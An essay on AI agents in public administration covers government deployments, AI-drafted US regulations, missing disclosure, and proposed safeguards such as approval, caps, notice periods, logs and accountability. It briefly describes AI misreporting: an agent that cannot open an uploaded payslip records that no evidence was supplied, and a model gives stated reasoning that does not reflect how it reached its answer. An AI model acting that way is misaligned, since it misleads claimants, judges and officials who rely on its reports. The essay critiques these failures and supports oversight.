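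*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government AI into five types, from hand-coded rules to agents. It reviews 91 influential papers and finds that 41% drew broader conclusions than the system under study could support. Lessons from Robodebt, MiDAS and court risk scores may likewise not apply to agents, because the first two ran on hand-coded rules and most court risk scores are simple formulas. A reviewer can check those systems' outputs one at a time, but an agent takes a series of actions, so somebody has to supervise it while it runs.

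### What governments have deployed

Most systems that governments describe in public still have narrow powers. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) gives two examples that do a lot without an official's approval. One is Brazil's Alice, which continuously checks public purchasing for signs of fraud and waste. In 2023 it analysed nearly 191,000 purchases and triggered 203 audits. The time to process an audit fell from 400 days to eight. Alice can raise an alert by itself, but the alert leads to an audit, where somebody can still find that nothing was wrong.

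Iceland's Askur, a chatbot on the government's main website, handles 90% of the public's correspondence, so officials presumably don't approve each reply. It mainly gives information and helps people use services, but a wrong answer can make someone miss a deadline and lose a benefit.

Rystrøm and colleagues report that Estonia is adding a language model to Bürokratt, previously a rule-based chatbot, so that it can decide which government data to look up for a complicated question. This brings Bürokratt closer to being an agent, and the long-term plan is for it to coordinate the agents of different agencies. *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*, published in The Regulatory Review, reports that Albania has announced that an AI avatar will choose the winners of all government supply contracts, which are worth more than $1 billion a year.

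Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026), which sets technology policy for the federal government, published a standard for AI agents on June 4. Agencies may keep a human "in the loop", which usually means that an official approves a step before it happens, or "on the loop", where the agent runs by itself while an official watches and intervenes if needed. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Whole of AI lifecycle* lists human intervention in "irreversible or high-risk actions" as a safeguard. An agency that regards a small debt as refundable and low-risk could therefore let an agent demand payment without an official's approval.

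The OECD's *Governing with agentic AI* presents the shared view of officials from several governments that agents could be valuable, but that their abilities are growing faster than the controls on them.

### AI in U.S. rulemaking

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) reports that American agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". Some of these uses help write regulations. A regulation covers everyone in the same position, so nobody gets an individual hearing on it. The public takes part instead through notice and comment, a slow procedure in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments, and explains the final rule in a preamble that answers the main objections. In Caputo's example, changing one number in an air quality standard for fine particles took three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page preamble.

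In December 2025 the Department of Transportation showed more than 100 employees how to draft rules with Gemini, Google's language model. ProPublica's *Transportation Department Plans to Use AI to Write Regulations* (2026) reports that the presenter expected Gemini to do 80% to 90% of the work and called most of what goes into preambles "word salad". The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted rules to go from idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. "We want good enough," he said. The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule.

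Staff were alarmed because mistakes in transport rules can kill people. One recalled that the document Gemini produced in the demonstration seemed to lack the text of the regulation. The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, which left fewer people to catch mistakes. Some of the department's ambition may be for show. Two senior technology officials in the administration doubted its claim to be leading a federal effort, and one called it "very much a marketing thing".

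Other agencies use AI for narrower steps. The Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts the documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). The Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to analyse public comments. It also reports former officials' warnings that courts may overturn rules made with AI.

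Combining AI tools can weaken notice and comment. If one model drafts the rule, another summarises the comments and a third writes the answers, an agency can complete every step without any official having considered an objection. A transit official at the Transportation Department predicted that people would eventually just monitor "AI-to-AI interactions". Faster drafting does not by itself weaken the process, because the public can still object.

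The Administrative Procedure Act may already require agencies to disclose some uses of AI. In *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Ascher notes that agencies must reveal the critical facts behind a proposed rule and explain the assumptions in any computer model they rely on. Through the comment process, his organisation asked the federal personnel agency whether it had used AI on a proposed rule and, if so, to disclose the prompts, the outputs and the checks staff had made. He concedes that the law may not cover every use of AI.

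To challenge a rule on the ground that AI wrote it, someone must first know that AI wrote it, and agencies do not disclose this for particular rules, notes Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University. In her abstract, published in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), she argues that a legal presumption makes this worse. Courts assume that officials did their work properly unless there is evidence otherwise, and the agency holds the evidence of how it used AI.

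Software contracts can limit disclosure too. An article on Notice & Comment, a blog about administrative law, argues that the usual rules for buying commercial products make it hard for agencies to demand a model's training data or audit logs. The Center for Progressive Reform sees the same conflict in the federal housing department and consumer finance bureau's use of an AI tool called SweetREX. This hinders anyone who wants to examine the model, but an agency can save its own prompts, outputs and staff edits. A judge could learn more from these than from the training data about who made the decision.

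### Reasons that nobody weighed

A detailed explanation used to be fairly good evidence that somebody had studied the case, because writing one took hours. In practice, that work also limited how many people an agency could act against. In an example with invented numbers, if an officer needs two hours to read a file and explain the decision, 100,000 decisions take 200,000 hours, or about 110 officers working for a year. If an AI agent does the same work for $1 a letter, the agency pays $100,000, and every letter cites the person's own dates and documents. The agency has then formally given each person individual reasons, even if no official has opened any of the files.

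The government's poor paperwork, such as Bushireddy's vague letter and the emails about the fifteen-minute decision, helped the foreign students who lost their status records in 2025. An AI agent could have written 5,500 memos, each describing an arrest and explaining why it made the student a danger. Bushireddy would still have won under the regulation, but the students would have struggled much more to show that nobody had considered their cases.

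American courts depend heavily on agencies' records of how they made their decisions. Caputo traces this practice to disputes over railway rates. In 1913 the Supreme Court declined to second-guess an expert commission's conclusions, but it would check whether the commission had enough evidence and had followed a fair procedure. Judges could not repeat the expert analysis, so they examined the record. Justice John Paul Stevens admitted during a later case about air pollution, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." This kind of review works only if the record accurately describes how the agency decided.

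Rystrøm and colleagues warn that a language model's stated reasons do not necessarily reflect what produced its answer, and that people can find them persuasive anyway. The Australian standard suggests recording an agent's written reasoning, for instance by prompting it to "think step-by-step". A reviewer can read that record, but it does not prove how the agent reached its result.

Agents can also fail to report that something went wrong. Suppose an agent can't open a claimant's uploaded payslip and writes that the claimant supplied no evidence. A judge who reads the file would take this for a finding. MiDAS made a cruder version of the same mistake with people who never received its questionnaires. Rystrøm and colleagues found no evaluation that accurately measures how well agents do administrative work. An agency could at least test its agent before launch by planting unreadable files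 and contradictory records in practice cases and counting how often the agent mentions them.

Busy officials may not check an AI agent's work closely. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) argues that when approving a polished draft takes less work than reconstructing the evidence behind it, the people who formally decide end up ratifying what others prepared. Niu's model is imperial China, where Tang dynasty eunuchs who began as the emperor's messengers came to choose which reports reached him first, and so which problems seemed urgent. Niu also compares countries between 2016 and 2024 and finds fewer publicly recorded AI failures in more capable and digitised states. Niu suspects that these states are hiding their failures inside the bureaucracy, but they may simply have had fewer.

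### The case that agents make procedure affordable

Agencies could use cheap agents to improve procedure as well as to imitate it. In Robodebt, an agent could have requested pay records from the employers in all 866,857 files, followed up with those that did not answer, and worked out what each person earned in each fortnight. In Michigan, an agent could have noticed the returned mail and searched for a newer address. Agents could also explain a refusal in plain language and tell people which missing document would change the result. For someone like Eldridge, a quick, careful first decision might have helped more than a late hearing.

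Cheaper safeguards also change the result of the *Mathews* test. Suppose an extra check prevents a wrongful loss of $1,000 in 2% of cases, an average benefit of $20 per case. A court would probably not require the check if it cost $50, but if it cost $5, the test would favour the claimant, and the agency could no longer argue that reviewing everyone's evidence is too expensive.

Caputo makes the broadest version of this argument. As technology creates harder problems, government needs more expertise, and courts, Congress and the public then struggle to understand what it does. Legal requirements for records and procedure have grown in response, making agencies both slow and hard to follow. In Caputo's view, the Supreme Court is now trying to make government simpler by sacrificing some of its expertise. AI could instead make complex government "scrutable", meaning that outsiders can understand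 a decision and identify who is responsible for it. A judge or a citizen could easily use AI to search thousands of pages of evidence and test whether the agency's assumptions hold up, instead of just confirming that the paperwork exists.

Caputo proposes three legal changes to support this:

- a dossier for each AI system, which records its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions and becomes part of the record a court reviews;
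- a trigger that requires new procedure when an update to the system in effect changes the rule it applies;
- "deference to audit", under which courts trust an agency's AI because the agency has tested it to set standards, not because the agency is expert.

The trigger would have been useful in Australia's aged-care programme, where the health department defended its assessment tool by citing trials of earlier versions. An audit would have exposed MiDAS's high error rate. Audits protect individuals less well, because a system with a low error rate might pass, and each person it wronged would still need a way to prove the error.

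The argument also assumes that agencies want to find their mistakes. Human Services went ahead with averaging although it knew the method inflated debts. An agent that collected proper pay records would have erased many of those debts, along with the savings officials had promised the cabinet. Caputo accepts that politics may block the reforms and that agencies and courts may carry them out badly.

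### Whether AI weakens institutions

Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, would reject the bargain altogether. They call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" because the systems erode expertise, cut short decision-making and isolate people from one another. In their view, outsiders accept an institution's decisions partly because its members learn the work from each other, argue and sometimes change course.

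Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University's law school, objects that Hartzog and Silbey compare AI with institutions as they are supposed to work, when many already work badly. He wrote his reply with help from Anthropic's Claude, and Paul Horwitz sets it out in a review for Jotwell. For a person who can't afford a lawyer, Perlman argues, the alternative to imperfect help from AI is often no help. He would weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each use. Horwitz suggests that Hartzog and Silbey are arguing for precaution instead, because they think the damage would be catastrophic and permanent.

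Perlman's question is a good one. In the Dutch childcare scandal, human officials ruined families, and human judges upheld the decisions for years. But Arkansas's care algorithm showed that the loss of expertise that worries Hartzog and Silbey is also real.

The legal scholar Michael Livermore, who wrote the article in The Regulatory Review, thinks that even a perfect algorithm would make power easier to abuse, because officials can argue with their superiors or delay orders they oppose, while software follows instructions. Having "isolated workers in cubicles clicking 'approve'" would not restore that resistance. Michigan's experience supports his view. Before software took over the job, examiners there were reluctant to accuse people of fraud, and the automated findings stopped only after staff warned the director.

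But resistance has often failed. The Australian officials who doubted that averaging was lawful mostly kept quiet, and immigration staff ended the students' records as ordered. The same friction also delays payments people are owed. Livermore's argument is therefore strongest when an agency acts against somebody, and fairly weak when it approves a claim.

### Five safeguards tested on the earlier cases

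*Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) draws on interviews with six German officials, who described specialist units that review a project only when it starts or changes. Agents act too often for this to be enough, so oversight would have to be continuous. Much of it would fall to the departments that use the agent, whose staff are already overloaded. The paper therefore recommends controls that non-technical staff can understand, and a fallback to people where old computer systems hide part of the process. Six interviews are thin evidence, but the OECD's survey also found gaps in oversight. Only 14 of 36 countries required a risk assessment before launching an AI system, and only 11 audited systems afterwards. The survey covers 2023 and 2024, so some countries may have improved since.

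**Approval before irreversible acts.** Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from IMDA, advises organisations to define an agent's limits and permissions in advance. Deciding which acts are irreversible is hard. The Australian standard includes "rollback", which restores a system to its last safe state, but restoring the foreign students' records did not undo the disruption to their studies and jobs. Approval is also a weak safeguard when given in bulk, as when an official approved the students' terminations all at once. The rule would have to require separate approval for each person, from someone who has opened the file.

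A legal cap on the number of people an agency can act against each year would restore the limit that staffing used to impose. The agency could set the cap by dividing the number of wrong decisions it will tolerate each year by its measured error rate, which would reward accuracy. With a tolerance of 400 wrong decisions and an error rate of 2%, it could act against 20,000 people, and cutting the rate to 0.5% would raise the cap to 80,000. Robodebt would have hit the lower cap in the first week of its full launch. Some real fraud would go unpunished under a cap, as it did when investigators were scarce. Independent reviewers would also have to measure the error rate, because the agency would gain from understating it.

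A month's notice before the decision took effect would have let Bushireddy send proof that prosecutors had dropped her case. It would have done little for the people in Michigan who never learned of the accusation. The notice period should therefore start when the person receives the notice, not when the agent sends it. Agencies would need an exception for emergencies, such as a student who threatens to kill a teacher, and would lose some money by paying ineligible people for longer.

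A log open to the person affected is most useful when it lists which files the agent opened, which searches failed, which version of the rule it applied and how long an official spent on the case. Ordinary software can record all this, so the log need not rely on the agent's own account. In Robodebt, such a log would have shown people that nobody had contacted their employer. The Australian standard's criterion on explanations calls for auditable records but doesn't mention giving them to the person affected. Agencies may object that logs would teach cheats how to avoid detection. That concern can justify hiding how a system selects cases, but not the evidence it used against a particular person.

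The Australian standard requires agencies to make a person accountable for an agent's decisions, even when the agent takes many steps on its own. This does little good if that person takes the blame but can't control the agent. Michigan's director could turn off the automated findings, but she was immune from damages, so the state paid the compensation. The accountable person therefore needs the authority to stop the system, and the agency needs to pay for the system's mistakes. Only seven of the 36 countries in the OECD's survey had an accountability framework for misuse or errors of generative AI.
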